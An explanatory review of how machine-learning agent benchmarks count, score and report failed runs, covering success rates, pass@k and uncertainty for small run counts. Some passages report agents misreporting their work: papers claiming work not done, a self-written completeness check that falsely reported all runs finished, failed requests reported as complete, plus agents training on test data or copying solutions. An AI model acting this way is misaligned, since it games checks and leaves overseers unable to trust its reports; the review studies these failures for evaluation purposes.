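# When machine-learning agents produce no working program: how benchmarks count, score and report failed runs

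## What counts as failing to produce a working program?

A machine-learning engineering agent is software that uses a large language model to build other machine-learning models. A user supplies a dataset and a goal, such as predicting which patients will fall ill, and the agent writes code, runs it, reads the output and revises the code until it has a trained model or a file of predictions. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that are scored automatically. Some runs produce no result to score, because the code crashes, time runs out, or the agent saves its predictions in a format the scoring program can't read. Researchers have to decide whether and how to count these runs, and their decision can change which agent ranks first.

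### Agents, tasks and runs

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a language model, which plans and chooses the next action, and the software around it, called the agent framework. The framework shows the model what has happened so far, executes the commands in its reply and adds the results to the record before the next round. A fault in either part can make a run fail.

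Frameworks differ in how much they let the model do. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) compared two arrangements in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. In one, the model gets a task description and an overview of the data, and must return a complete script in a single reply. If the script fails, the framework sends back the error message and asks again. In the other, the model works in a session where it can open the data files, run code and fix mistakes before it submits anything. This direct access improved results more than any other change they tested, and current coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex work this way.

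A typical task comes from *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which adapts 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. Each task has a written description, a dataset, scoring code and a snapshot of the human leaderboard. The agent sees the correct answers (labels) for the training examples but not for the test examples. The scoring code compares the agent's predictions with the hidden test labels using a metric such as accuracy, the share of examples classified correctly. The agent has 24 hours to put a file called submission.csv in a particular folder. During that time it can use a tool any number of times to check whether a file is valid, but the tool gives no score.

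Other benchmarks vary this setup. Rank and colleagues give the agent ten hours on one graphics processor and ask for a trained language model instead of a prediction file. *NatureBench* (2026) takes its 90 tasks from papers in the Nature family of journals. The agent has four hours and can request its score on the hidden test set while working.

*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research tasks, defines a run as one agent working on one task from the start to the final submission. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, formally describe a run as a loop. At each step, the model receives the task, the available tools and every earlier action with its outcome, then produces a new action, usually a piece of code. The computer executes the code and returns an observation, such as printed output, an error or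 an intermediate score. The action and observation are added to the history. The loop stops when the agent submits, reaches the maximum number of steps or hits an error that ends the run. The evaluation software, which is the benchmark's own code for checking and scoring submissions, processes the agent's output only after the loop stops.

An error during a run does not make it a failed run. Rank and colleagues print the log of a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a small model, Gemma-3-4B, at writing short Python functions. The first training job used 203,178 examples and timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and training finished. The next evaluation crashed because a configuration file was missing from the model's folder. The agent downloaded the file and trained once more, and the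 final model solved 37.3% of 150 test problems. The untrained model had solved none of the 20 it was given. If the run had stopped at the time-out or the crash, it might have left nothing usable.

### Where a run can break down

Some runs end before the agent has produced a usable program. The company that hosts a language model can refuse to continue, as happened in two runs of Gemini 4 Argon in *FrontierCS 2*, which counts both as failures. Chan and colleagues saw one agent framework repeatedly open files thousands of lines long, which filled the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Two of their three frameworks tended to end runs early, sometimes within minutes, although the instructions told the agent to keep improving its score for the full 24 hours. An agent can also fail because of small errors. In *AgenticDataBench* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis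 agents, Codex running on the model Qwen3.5 often wrote commands with missing quotation marks or invalid arguments and failed to repair them.

More often, the agent produces code that crashes. *iML* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tries to diagnose and repair such crashes. The causes it lists are syntax errors, missing software packages, library functions that have changed since the model learned them, wrong file paths, and arrays whose dimensions do not match.

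Code without errors can still run out of time or memory. There are usually two time limits, one for the whole run and one for each command, and *AgenticDataBench* lists the two kinds of time-out as separate failures. When Chan and colleagues tested AIDE, a framework that searches through many versions of a script, they allowed 24 hours in total and nine hours for any single execution. A program that needs ten hours to train would fail under that rule even if the agent started it immediately. Agents in the same experiments also launched commands that overloaded the machine's disk or memory, which killed the process and ended the run early. Looser limits do not always help, and in AgenticDataBench, raising the overall limit only prolonged unproductive loops.

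A program may also finish without producing any output, or save its output in the wrong place. Under the MLE-bench instructions, a run that leaves no submission.csv at the stated location is a failed attempt. Chan and colleagues modified AIDE to treat any script that produced no such file as faulty, even if it ran without errors. *DataSense-Bench* (2026), in which agents select and rank training data for other models, checks separately whether the agent's program finished and whether it produced a valid deliverable. If the first attempt produces no valid deliverable, the agent may try once more within the same four-hour limit.

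A run can produce a file in the wrong format, such as one with a missing column or too few rows. This failure is the weakest evidence of the underlying model's quality, because an excellent classifier whose predictions are under the wrong column heading gets the same result as no classifier. It is also the easiest failure to avoid when the benchmark supplies a tool for checking the file, but Chan and colleagues found that agents did not always use theirs, even though the instructions encouraged them to.

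The final category is submissions that the evaluation software can score but that break the rules. In MLE-bench, predictions must come from a trained model and not from the agent's own knowledge, and Chan and colleagues disqualify a submission whose code is more than 60% similar to a published Kaggle solution. Rank and colleagues use a second language model as a judge to look for agents that trained on the test questions or swapped in a different model. A run that the judge flags receives the untrained model's score, so it still counts in the average. Under NatureBench's rules, a flagged run has no score. Although the programs in these cases work, this section includes them because they can leave the same gap in the results table as a crash.

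### Where benchmarks draw the line

Benchmarks count a run as successful at different points in this sequence. *Agentomics-ML* (Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on genetic data, requires a working inference script, meaning a program that loads the trained model and makes predictions on new data. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a set of medical prediction tasks, requires a prediction file that passes a format check. *NatureBench* counts a task as completed only if the submission receives a score and a judge accepts how the agent obtained it.

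The phrase "executable code" therefore covers quite different requirements. An inference script has to run again after the agent has finished, on data the agent never saw, so the agent must save the model and every preprocessing step it depends on. A prediction file would pass even if the code that made it could not be rerun. Martinek and colleagues attribute most of AIDE's failures on their tasks to programming errors and to missing scripts or other files needed for inference. The missing files would not have mattered on a benchmark that collects only predictions.

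Requiring a judge's approval as well makes more runs count as failures. In NatureBench, the agent built on GPT-5.5 obtained a score on 98.9% of tasks, but the judge accepted only 84.4%. The difference is 13 of the 90 tasks, all of which would count as successes under a rule that required only a scorable file. Readers cannot compare success rates from different benchmarks without knowing which rule each one used.

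None of these rules guarantees a good program. Le and colleagues point out that code can run without error and still be wrong because the agent made false assumptions about the data. Auto-MD-bench gives each agent a file of uninformative predictions to show the format, and an agent that returned this file unchanged would have a valid run by the benchmark's definition. Martinek and colleagues list two combinations of agent and dataset that count as partly successful although the best model reached an accuracy of exactly 0.500, which is no better than chance if the two classes in those datasets are equally common.

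*TimeSeriesGym* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built around data recorded over time, tests separately whether a submission is valid and whether it is reasonable. A submission is valid if the scoring code returns any score. To be reasonable, it must beat the median entry on the public leaderboard for Kaggle tasks, or show a genuine attempt at the problem for other tasks, rather than invented output in the right format. AIDE with GPT-4.1 made valid submissions on 57.3% of the tasks and reasonable ones on 12.5%. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.1, so these percentages are out of date, but the distinction between the two tests still applies.

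### Three quantities

For each run, let V equal 1 if the run is valid under the benchmark's rule and 0 if it is not. Let Y be the score of the model or predictions that the agent delivered. When V is 0, Y is undefined rather than zero or low, because there is nothing to score.

From V and Y a benchmark can compute three averages:

- The **success rate**, *p*, is the mean of V over all runs.
- The **score on valid runs**, *m*, is the mean of Y over the runs where V is 1.
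- The **penalized score** is an average over all runs, and it needs a value, *f*, to stand in for the missing Y wherever V is 0.

When every run has equal weight, the penalized score is

*p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

The success rate and the score on valid runs come from the data. The value *f* does not. Somebody has to choose it, and the choice matters more as the success rate falls. (Benchmarks that average within each task before averaging across tasks can get slightly different totals, since a task with one valid run then weighs as much as a task with three.)

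An invented example shows how far the three can differ. Two agents each attempt four tasks, with one run per task. Every task is to sort examples into two equally common classes, and the metric is accuracy.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Success rate | Score on valid runs | Penalized score, *f* = 0 | Penalized score, *f* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
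| Agent B | 0.90 | 0.80 | failed | failed | 50% | 0.850 | 0.425 | 0.675 |

Agent A has the higher success rate, and Agent B has the higher score on valid runs. The leader on the penalized score depends on *f*, the score given to a failed run, which is all that changes between the last two columns. A leads by a wide margin when *f* = 0, and B leads narrowly when *f* = 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing on these tasks. The two agents tie at *f* = 0.45.

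Published results contain similar reversals. Zhou and colleagues, who built the synthetic sandbox, trained two versions of the language model Qwen3-8B and tested them on 22 MLE-bench tasks. The version trained to imitate a stronger model made valid submissions on 16 tasks (72.7%), and the version that learned by trial and error in the sandbox did so on 14 (63.6%). Yet the sandbox version did well enough to earn a Kaggle medal on five tasks (22.7%), against three (13.6%) for the imitation-trained version. A medal rate is a penalized score in which Y is 1 for a medal and 0 otherwise, and here *f* = 0 is hard to dispute, since an agent that submits nothing cannot win a medal.

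## How often do agents still fail to deliver anything that can be scored?

Failed runs used to be common on MLE-bench but are now rare for the strongest systems. In 2024, GPT-4o made no valid submission in almost half of its runs. By June 2026, three systems had made a valid submission in every run. Smaller language models and some combinations of model and framework still fail often. The failure rate also depends on what a benchmark accepts as a success. Even the best agents fail most tasks on two benchmarks from October 2026 that check whether the work does what the user asked for.

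### MLE-bench in 2024

Chan and colleagues reported how many runs made a submission, made a valid one, beat the median human entry and won a medal. The medal thresholds follow Kaggle's rules, under which a bronze requires finishing in the top 40% when there are fewer than 100 teams, or in the top 10% when there are 1,000 or more. They tested four language models in AIDE, which was built for Kaggle competitions, and also ran GPT-4o in two general-purpose frameworks, OpenHands and MLAB.

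| Framework | Language model | Made a submission | Valid submission | Above median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 98.4% | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 70.7% | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.9% | 51.1% | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 46.3% | 27.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 59.1% | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 65.6% | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

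With GPT-4o in AIDE, 29.3% of runs ended with no submission, and another 15.8% ended with a file that the scoring code rejected. With the stronger o1-preview, only 1.6% of runs ended with no submission, but 15.6% still ended with a rejected file, even though the agent could have checked its files before submitting them.

The share of runs with a valid submission did not reflect some large differences between frameworks. GPT-4o made valid submissions about equally often in AIDE and OpenHands (the 2.9-point gap is smaller than the standard error of the OpenHands figure), but it won medals twice as often in AIDE. MLAB made a valid submission in 44.3% of runs and won a medal in fewer than 1%.

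These failure rates are partly due to how immature the frameworks were. In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Chan and colleagues warned that agents don't "just work" and that it is easy to underestimate a model's ability. The common problems they listed included faulty tools and agents that got into states they could not recover from.

### How far the gap has closed

In *MLEvolve*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared their own system with earlier ones on all 75 MLE-bench tasks, using results from the public leaderboard or the original papers for the earlier systems. The table below gives the year of the paper that describes each system. It omits AIDE with o1-preview, whose valid-submission rate appears above.

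| System | Language model | Year | Valid submission | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 100.0% | 65.3% |
| AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 100.0% | 63.1% |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | 100.0% | 62.7% |
| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | 98.7% | 56.0% |
| AIRA-Dojo | o3 | 2025 | 97.5% | 31.6% |
| FM-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 96.9% | 43.6% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 2026 | 95.6% | 56.4% |
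| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 93.8% | 44.0% |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 93.3% | 29.3% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 2025 | 53.3% | 35.1% |
| Leeroo | Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | 50.7% | 50.7% |

Nine of the eleven systems made valid submissions in at least 93% of runs. The best 2024 result was 82.8%, so the failure rate has fallen from about one run in six to one in fifteen or fewer. *The FM Agent* (2025), released in October 2025, described its rate of 96.89% as matching or exceeding that of every other agent it compared. Five systems in the table now exceed it. The systems differ in language model, hardware and time limit, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from better frameworks.

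The design of these frameworks explains part of it. MLEvolve can create up to 500 candidate programs in 12 hours. One component checks new code for import and naming errors before it runs, and another uses error messages to repair crashes. The run fails only if no candidate produces a usable file. Crashes also use little of the time limit, because a failing program usually crashes within seconds, whereas a successful one has to train to completion (Ko, Wang and colleagues, *MLE-World*, 2026). Some frameworks also keep a less demanding job as a fallback. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes a run in which a large job could not start, so the system switched to a lighter one and produced a valid submission in 13.91 seconds.

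R&D-Agent and Leeroo don't fit the trend, and their low rates of valid submissions may not reflect crashes. R&D-Agent's rate has a standard error of zero, so it made valid submissions on exactly 40 of the 75 tasks in each of three repetitions. Random crashes would rarely give the same total three times. Leeroo has the same figure, 50.7%, for valid submissions, above-median results and medals. That would mean every valid submission won a medal, but it seems more likely that the records are incomplete.

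The success rate barely distinguishes the other nine systems. AIRA-Dojo and MLEvolve are only 2.5 points apart on valid submissions but almost 34 points apart on medals. The success rate also no longer reflects task difficulty. MLEvolve made a valid submission on every task, but its medal rate fell from 80.3% on the easiest tasks to 64.0% on the middle group and 46.7% on the hardest.

Fewer failed runs also explain only a small part of the progress since 2024. About 20% of o1-preview's valid submissions won medals. If its failed runs had produced valid submissions and won medals at the same rate, its overall medal rate would have risen from 16.9% to about 20%. MLEvolve reached 65.3%, and ScienceFlow 70.22% in August 2026, so most of the gain came from better predictions.

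General-purpose coding agents have caught up with these specialised systems. In *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (August 2026) ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 once on each of the 75 tasks. It won medals on 55 (73.3%) and had accepted scores on 70 (93.3%). The other five have no score after a screen for severe cheating, so some or all of those runs may have produced working programs that broke the rules. All five count as tasks without a medal.

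### Where the success rate still separates agents

Small models still fail often enough for the rate of valid submissions to be informative. In April 2026, Zhou and colleagues published results on the 22 easiest MLE-bench tasks using ReAct, a simple framework in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Off-the-shelf Qwen3 models with 8 to 30 billion parameters made valid submissions on 68.2% to 72.7% of tasks, and the much larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so on 95.5%, a gap of five or six tasks.

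Changing the framework can close this gap or widen it. Qwen3-14B made valid submissions on 72.7% of those tasks in ReAct and on all of them in AIDE. Zhou and colleagues also took 62 other Kaggle tasks from the MLE-Dojo benchmark. The same model succeeded on 27.4% of these in the benchmark's own framework, MLE-Agent, and on 74.2% in AIDE. MLE-Agent itself works, since Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 91.9% with it. But the 30-billion-parameter model did better in MLE-Agent (71.0%) than in AIDE (59.7%). A success rate therefore depends on both the model and the framework, and a low rate may rise when either is replaced.

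Training can make a model more dependent on one framework. Zhou and colleagues trained the Qwen3 models to imitate recordings of Claude 4.5 Sonnet working in a different framework from MLE-Agent. In MLE-Agent, the 30-billion-parameter model's success rate then fell from 71.0% to 17.7%, and the 14-billion-parameter model's fell from 27.4% to 3.2%. They attribute both drops to the change of framework. Training by trial and error instead raised the larger model's success rate in MLE-Agent to 83.9%. Up to 30% of the reward in that training was for producing a valid output file, so some of the difference between agents on this measure may come from whether their developers trained them to produce valid files.

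AIDE still fails fairly often in some recent experiments. In October 2026, Ko and colleagues ran it three times on each of 17 easier MLE-bench tasks, for 12 hours per run, and it made a valid submission in 78.4% of the 51 runs. They then added a small model that predicts what a program will print, including any error message, before the program runs, so the agent could use these predictions to choose between candidates. With one way of choosing, valid submissions rose to 96.1%, although that version won fewer gold medals than AIDE alone. Ko and colleagues had left out five tasks on which their agents rarely made progress, so the failure rates on all 22 would probably be higher.

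There is less evidence about unfamiliar data. In February 2026, Le and colleagues reported valid submissions on 90% of the MLE-bench tasks they used and medals on 45%. When they removed much of the task description, so the system had to infer more from the data, it succeeded 70% of the time. This suggests that agents fail more often when they know less about the data, but missing instructions are a different problem from an unfamiliar file format, and none of these studies changed only the format.

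### Code that runs but does the wrong thing

The results so far come from tasks where the agent starts from a dataset and must produce a file of predictions. Professional engineers more often change an existing system, and agents are much less reliable at that. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, October 2026) contains 212 tasks built from 31 public machine-learning codebases and uses 187 of them for evaluation. Tasks include making a data loader reject invalid records, saving information about a trained model, and adding a warning for when a deployed model's inputs start to change.

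An agent completes a task only if its code passes every test. Some tests check the new behaviour, and others check that existing functionality still works. To make the tests demanding, Tran and colleagues gave each task a flawed solution that an engineer might plausibly write. For example, it might calculate a feature differently in training and in use, or add a quality check that never rejects anything. Together, the new-behaviour tests must reject the flawed solution and accept a correct one. Many of the flawed solutions would run without an error, so they would pass a metric based only on whether code runs.

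The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 31.2% of the tasks (95% confidence interval 25.0% to 43.1%) but passed 68.7% of the tests. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed 19.4% of the tasks and passed 52.9% of the tests. The framework mattered here too, since GPT-5.5 completed only 16.9% of the tasks in a simpler framework. Newer models have since come out, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

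Tran and colleagues conclude that most failures come from partly correct code, not from a simple inability to edit files. Their breakdown supports the claim about editing better than the claim about partly correct code. Syntax errors caused fewer than 5% of failures for every agent. Code that did the wrong thing caused more than half of the failures for the three agents built on GPT models (56.8% for Codex), but only 33% to 42% for the three built on Claude models. Failed imports and missing software packages caused another 34% to 55% of the Claude agents' failures. These problems usually stop a program from running, so a simple check that the code executes would catch many of them.

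The breakdown gives a rough estimate that Codex's success rate would be about 70%, rather than 31.2%, if a program only had to run to count as a success. This assumes that every program in the "wrong functionality" category runs and that the other failures do not. Codex failed 68.8% of tasks, and 56.8% of those failures were in that category, which is about 39% of all tasks. Adding the 31.2% that it completed gives the 70%.

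The ranking of the agents could also change. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 in the simpler framework would score about 62% and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 about 53%, although Claude Code completed more tasks. The confidence intervals for those two completion rates overlap, so Claude Code may not be the better agent. Still, an agent that tends to fail by giving wrong answers will score higher on this metric than one that tends to fail because of broken imports, even if both complete the same number of tasks.

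### Open research problems

The strictest test of the work that agents deliver is in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), also published in October. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers. Nine agents attempted all 15 with no time limit, and each had to carry out the research and submit a new paper with its code and logs. In early experiments, agents had often stopped before finishing, so Lee and colleagues allowed up to five rounds in which the agent could review its work and continue.

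They graded each of the 135 submissions on three conditions. Integrity means that the paper is honest about what the agent did and found. Completeness means that all the required files and records are there. Sufficiency means that the results meet the standard the scientist set. Each condition consists of many separate items. Under strict grading a submission has to pass every item, and under a looser version it has to pass 90% of them. Converted into counts, the published percentages are:

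| Condition | Submissions passing every item | Submissions passing at least 90% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 21 of 135 | 31 of 135 |
| Completeness | 1 of 135 | 15 of 135 |
| Sufficiency | 0 of 135 | 12 of 135 |

No submission met all three conditions under strict grading, so the success rate was zero. Every submission contained enough to grade, so the rate would have been 100% under a rule that required only scorable output, like those of most benchmarks in the previous section. NatureBench's requirement that a judge approve each result also lowers its success rate, but by less.

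The success criterion is severe partly because it requires an agent to pass every item. GPT-6-Astra, the highest-scoring agent, passed 83.6% of the items about completeness and sufficiency. If a list had 20 items and an agent had an 84% chance of passing each one independently, it would pass the whole list about 3% of the time. Real items are not independent, but the example shows how an agent can do most of what a scientist asked for and still have a success rate near zero.

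Many of the failures were serious, however. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not done. A check that the output exists would find none of these problems, and an agent's own checks can miss them too. Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of the list of jobs it launched. It then wrote a completeness check based on the same list, so the check reported that all 41 runs were finished.

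GPT-6-Astra was also the judge, which may have inflated its lead over the other agents. But it passed none of its own submissions on all three conditions, so favouritism can't explain why every agent had a success rate of zero. A rate of zero for every agent, like a rate of 100%, can't rank them, but they can still be compared by the share of individual items they passed. On completeness and sufficiency together, that share ranged from 44.3% for GLM-5.3 to 83.6% for GPT-6-Astra.

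## What can a success rate from a handful of runs show?

Researchers usually run an agent one to five times on each task, because a single run can take a day. These runs are enough to distinguish an agent that almost always produces a scorable result from one that almost never does, but too few to estimate the success rate on any single task precisely. Even across a whole benchmark, they often can't distinguish two agents whose success rates differ by a few percentage points.

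### One task and many tasks

The success rate defined earlier pools all of a benchmark's runs and weights them equally. Researchers can instead give every task equal weight by calculating the share of each task's runs that are valid and averaging those shares.

Pooling all runs and averaging the success rates of each task give the same result when every task has the same number of runs. Suppose an agent runs ten times on a quick task, with nine valid runs, and twice on a slow task, with none. Pooling gives 9/12, or 75%, while averaging by task gives 45%. Run counts can become this uneven when researchers repeat quick tasks more often, or drop runs lost to an outage without replacing them. Averaging by task is usually the better summary, because a task's running time has little to do with its importance. However, the task average is more sensitive to results on tasks with few runs. One valid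 run on the slow task would raise it by 25 points, but would raise the pooled rate by only about 8.

### What counts as an attempt

"Success within five attempts" can mean several things. The agent may have made five separate runs, each starting from nothing. It may have had five chances to fix its code inside one run, reading the error message each time. Or it may have been limited to five steps, each a round of planning and executing code. Other benchmarks limit only the time.

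A step limit alone can reduce a success rate to zero. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Lu, Li and Huo (2025) gave 34 small programming tasks to agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now old models. With TaskWeaver, one of their three frameworks, the success rate was zero with a limit of one or two steps. It rose quickly between three and ten steps and hardly at all after that. The same agents solved 50% to 59% of the tasks under the full limit, so a benchmark with a two-step limit would have given a score of zero to agents that could solve at least half the tasks.

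Time limits matter less if agents stop early. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 software engineering tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests with a limit of two to four hours per request. Only 12% of failed requests came within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of failed requests, the agent reported the work complete and mentioned no problem.

The success rate of an agent that may repair its code is not comparable with that of an agent that gets a single try. Suppose one agent's code works 40% of the time on the first try, and its framework allows four repairs that each work 40% of the time. That agent succeeds in 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of runs. A second agent, which gets no repairs, succeeds in 70% of runs. The first agent has the higher success rate although it writes worse code. To compare the models, researchers would have to allow both the same number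 of repairs. The calculation assumes that each repair has the same chance of working, which is rarely true. An error message can make the next try more likely to work, but Lu and colleagues saw agents repeat the same failed sub-task in a loop.

### Failures inside a run

Some benchmarks measure these internal failures directly. In the February 2026 version of their benchmark, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, gave agents eight machine-learning research problems, each with working code to improve, and a budget of 100 steps per run. They defined two rates:

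- The **step success rate** is the number of steps that ran without error and gave a valid result, divided by the number of steps the agent carried out.
- The **step completion rate** is the number of steps the agent carried out, divided by the number it was allowed.

Multiplying the two gives the share of the whole budget that produced a valid result. The last column below multiplies the published averages, so it is approximate. The AI Scientist is a framework that generates many research ideas and tests each one separately.

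| Framework | Language model | Step success rate | Step completion rate | Valid steps per 100 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | GPT-5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 83 |
| The AI Scientist | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 1.00 | 80 |
| AIDE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 0.69 | 46 |
| AIDE | GPT-5 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 35 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 6 |

On step success alone, Claude Code ties for first place. But it carried out only about seven of its 100 steps, often because the model ended the run itself. AIDE sometimes stopped early because the cloud service running it failed.

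In May 2026, Zou and colleagues released a larger version with 18 tasks and replaced the two rates with one, the number of valid steps divided by 100. They also defined a step as one execution of the command that tests the agent's code, so planning uses no steps. They ran six frameworks on the same model, GPT-5.4, three times per task. AIDE had the highest share of valid steps (0.889) but came third on average improvement. The AI Scientist's second version had the lowest share (0.734) and came first. Over all 324 runs, the rank correlation between valid steps and final improvement was 0.086, which is not statistically significant. The final score depends on the best code the agent finds, so a crash only uses up one of the 100 steps. A low step success rate is therefore weak evidence that whole runs will fail.

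### The chance that at least one run works

People who use agents can also start several independent runs and keep any that works. Let *p* be the probability that one run on a given task is valid. Each run fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one valid run is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The any-success rate, which papers usually call pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, averaged over tasks. If each run succeeds with probability *p* = 20%, all five runs fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the agent has no successful run on about a third of such tasks.

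The formula works for one task at a time, and using a benchmark's average success rate in it can give a badly wrong answer. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on each of 500 tasks that involve fixing a reported problem in existing software. One agent succeeded in 34.4% of its runs. If every task had that success rate, at least one of five runs would succeed on 88% of tasks, and all five would succeed on 0.5%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so repeating a run on those tasks rarely changed the result.

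Estimating *p* from the same few runs adds another error. For the task with a true rate of 20%, the correct any-success rate for five runs is 67%. If researchers repeatedly made five runs and put the observed rate into the formula, their estimates would average 52%. Because the curve (1 − *p*)ᵏ bends upwards, an underestimate of *p* lowers the result more than an equal overestimate raises it.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give an estimator without this bias. Make *n* runs, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the *c* valid ones. Then work out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains at least one valid run:

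1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With ten runs, two of them valid, and *k* = 5, there are 252 possible groups, and 56 contain no valid run. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. When *n* equals *k*, the estimate for each task is simply 1 if any run was valid and 0 if none was. Chen and colleagues avoided such coarse estimates by generating 200 programs per problem, which is affordable for short functions but not for day-long runs.

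The any-success rate can rank agents differently from the success rate. Zeng and colleagues ran each model four times per task and counted a run as successful only if it met every request in the chain. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 17.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Argon in 10.1%, but Argon solved more tasks at least once (27.5% against 24.6%). Fable's 49 successful runs were spread over 17 tasks, and Argon's 28 over 19. On the tasks it solved at least once, Fable succeeded in about three of four runs, while Argon usually succeeded in one or two. A lead of two tasks is too small to show that Argon can solve more, but Fable was clearly more consistent on the tasks it solved.

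The two measures are nearly equal for a very consistent agent. *ScienceFlow* won a medal in at least one of three runs on 54 of the 75 MLE-bench tasks (72.0%), and its average medal rate per run was 70.22%. That average corresponds to 158 medals, compared with 162 if it had won one in every run on those 54 tasks.

### How uncertain a small count is

Martinek and colleagues used five runs for each dataset. If an agent fails all five runs on a task, the failures rule out a reliable agent, but its true success rate could still be well above zero. At a true rate of 45%, five failures in a row would happen with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5%, so 45% is the one-sided 95% upper bound.

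The usual formula for a confidence interval hides this. It takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and the standard error of a rate is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. When all runs fail or all succeed, that is zero, and so is the width of the interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared this interval with alternatives on simulated data. Even with 100 observations, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which adjusts for small samples, or a Bayesian interval. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is also safe, but tends to be wider than necessary. These are the two-sided 95% intervals for five runs:

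| Valid runs | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% | 0% to 52% |
| 3 of 5 | 17% to 103% | 23% to 88% | 15% to 95% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 48% to 100% |

Three valid runs out of five could come from an agent that usually fails or from one that nearly always succeeds. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't help when all five results are the same, because every resample is identical.

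Even many more runs may not show which of two reliable agents fails less often. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They made 156 runs each with a large model and a smaller one from the same family. Twelve of the large model's runs and six of the smaller model's produced no usable program, because the code could not be scored or broke the rules about data. If the two models were equally reliable, a difference at least this big would still arise about 22% of the time.

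A benchmark needs about 200 independent runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a success rate of 80% and one of 90%. This estimate comes from a common approximation, which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also use, that multiplies the variance by 16 and divides the result by the square of the difference between the two rates.

### Runs on the same task are not independent evidence

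A benchmark with 40 tasks and five runs per task provides 200 runs, but they are weaker evidence than 200 runs on different tasks. Five failures on one task may all come from the same unusual file format, and reveal little about the other 39. The uncertainty in a benchmark average has two sources, which are the differences between tasks and the luck of individual runs. With *T* tasks and *R* runs on each, the variance of the average is

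(variance between tasks)/*T* + (variance between runs of a task)/(*T* × *R*).

More runs per task shrink only the second term. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) derives a three-level version of this formula and shows the error that results from ignoring the grouping. Treating all the runs as independent divides both variances by *T* × *R*, which makes the task term too small by a factor of *R*. In an extreme case, an agent always succeeds on half of 20 tasks and always fails on the rest. With five runs per task, the correct standard error is about 11 percentage points, but ignoring the grouping gives 5.

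The difference is also large in real data. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate in *Multi-step SWE*, 18.5% of 276 runs. The usual formula, which treats the runs as independent, gives an interval of about 14% to 23%. Zeng and colleagues resampled whole tasks instead and got an interval of 11.6% to 25.7%, about one and a half times as wide.

The same method can compare two agents that attempted the same tasks:

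1. For each task, subtract agent B's success rate from agent A's.
2. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average the differences over the tasks drawn.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

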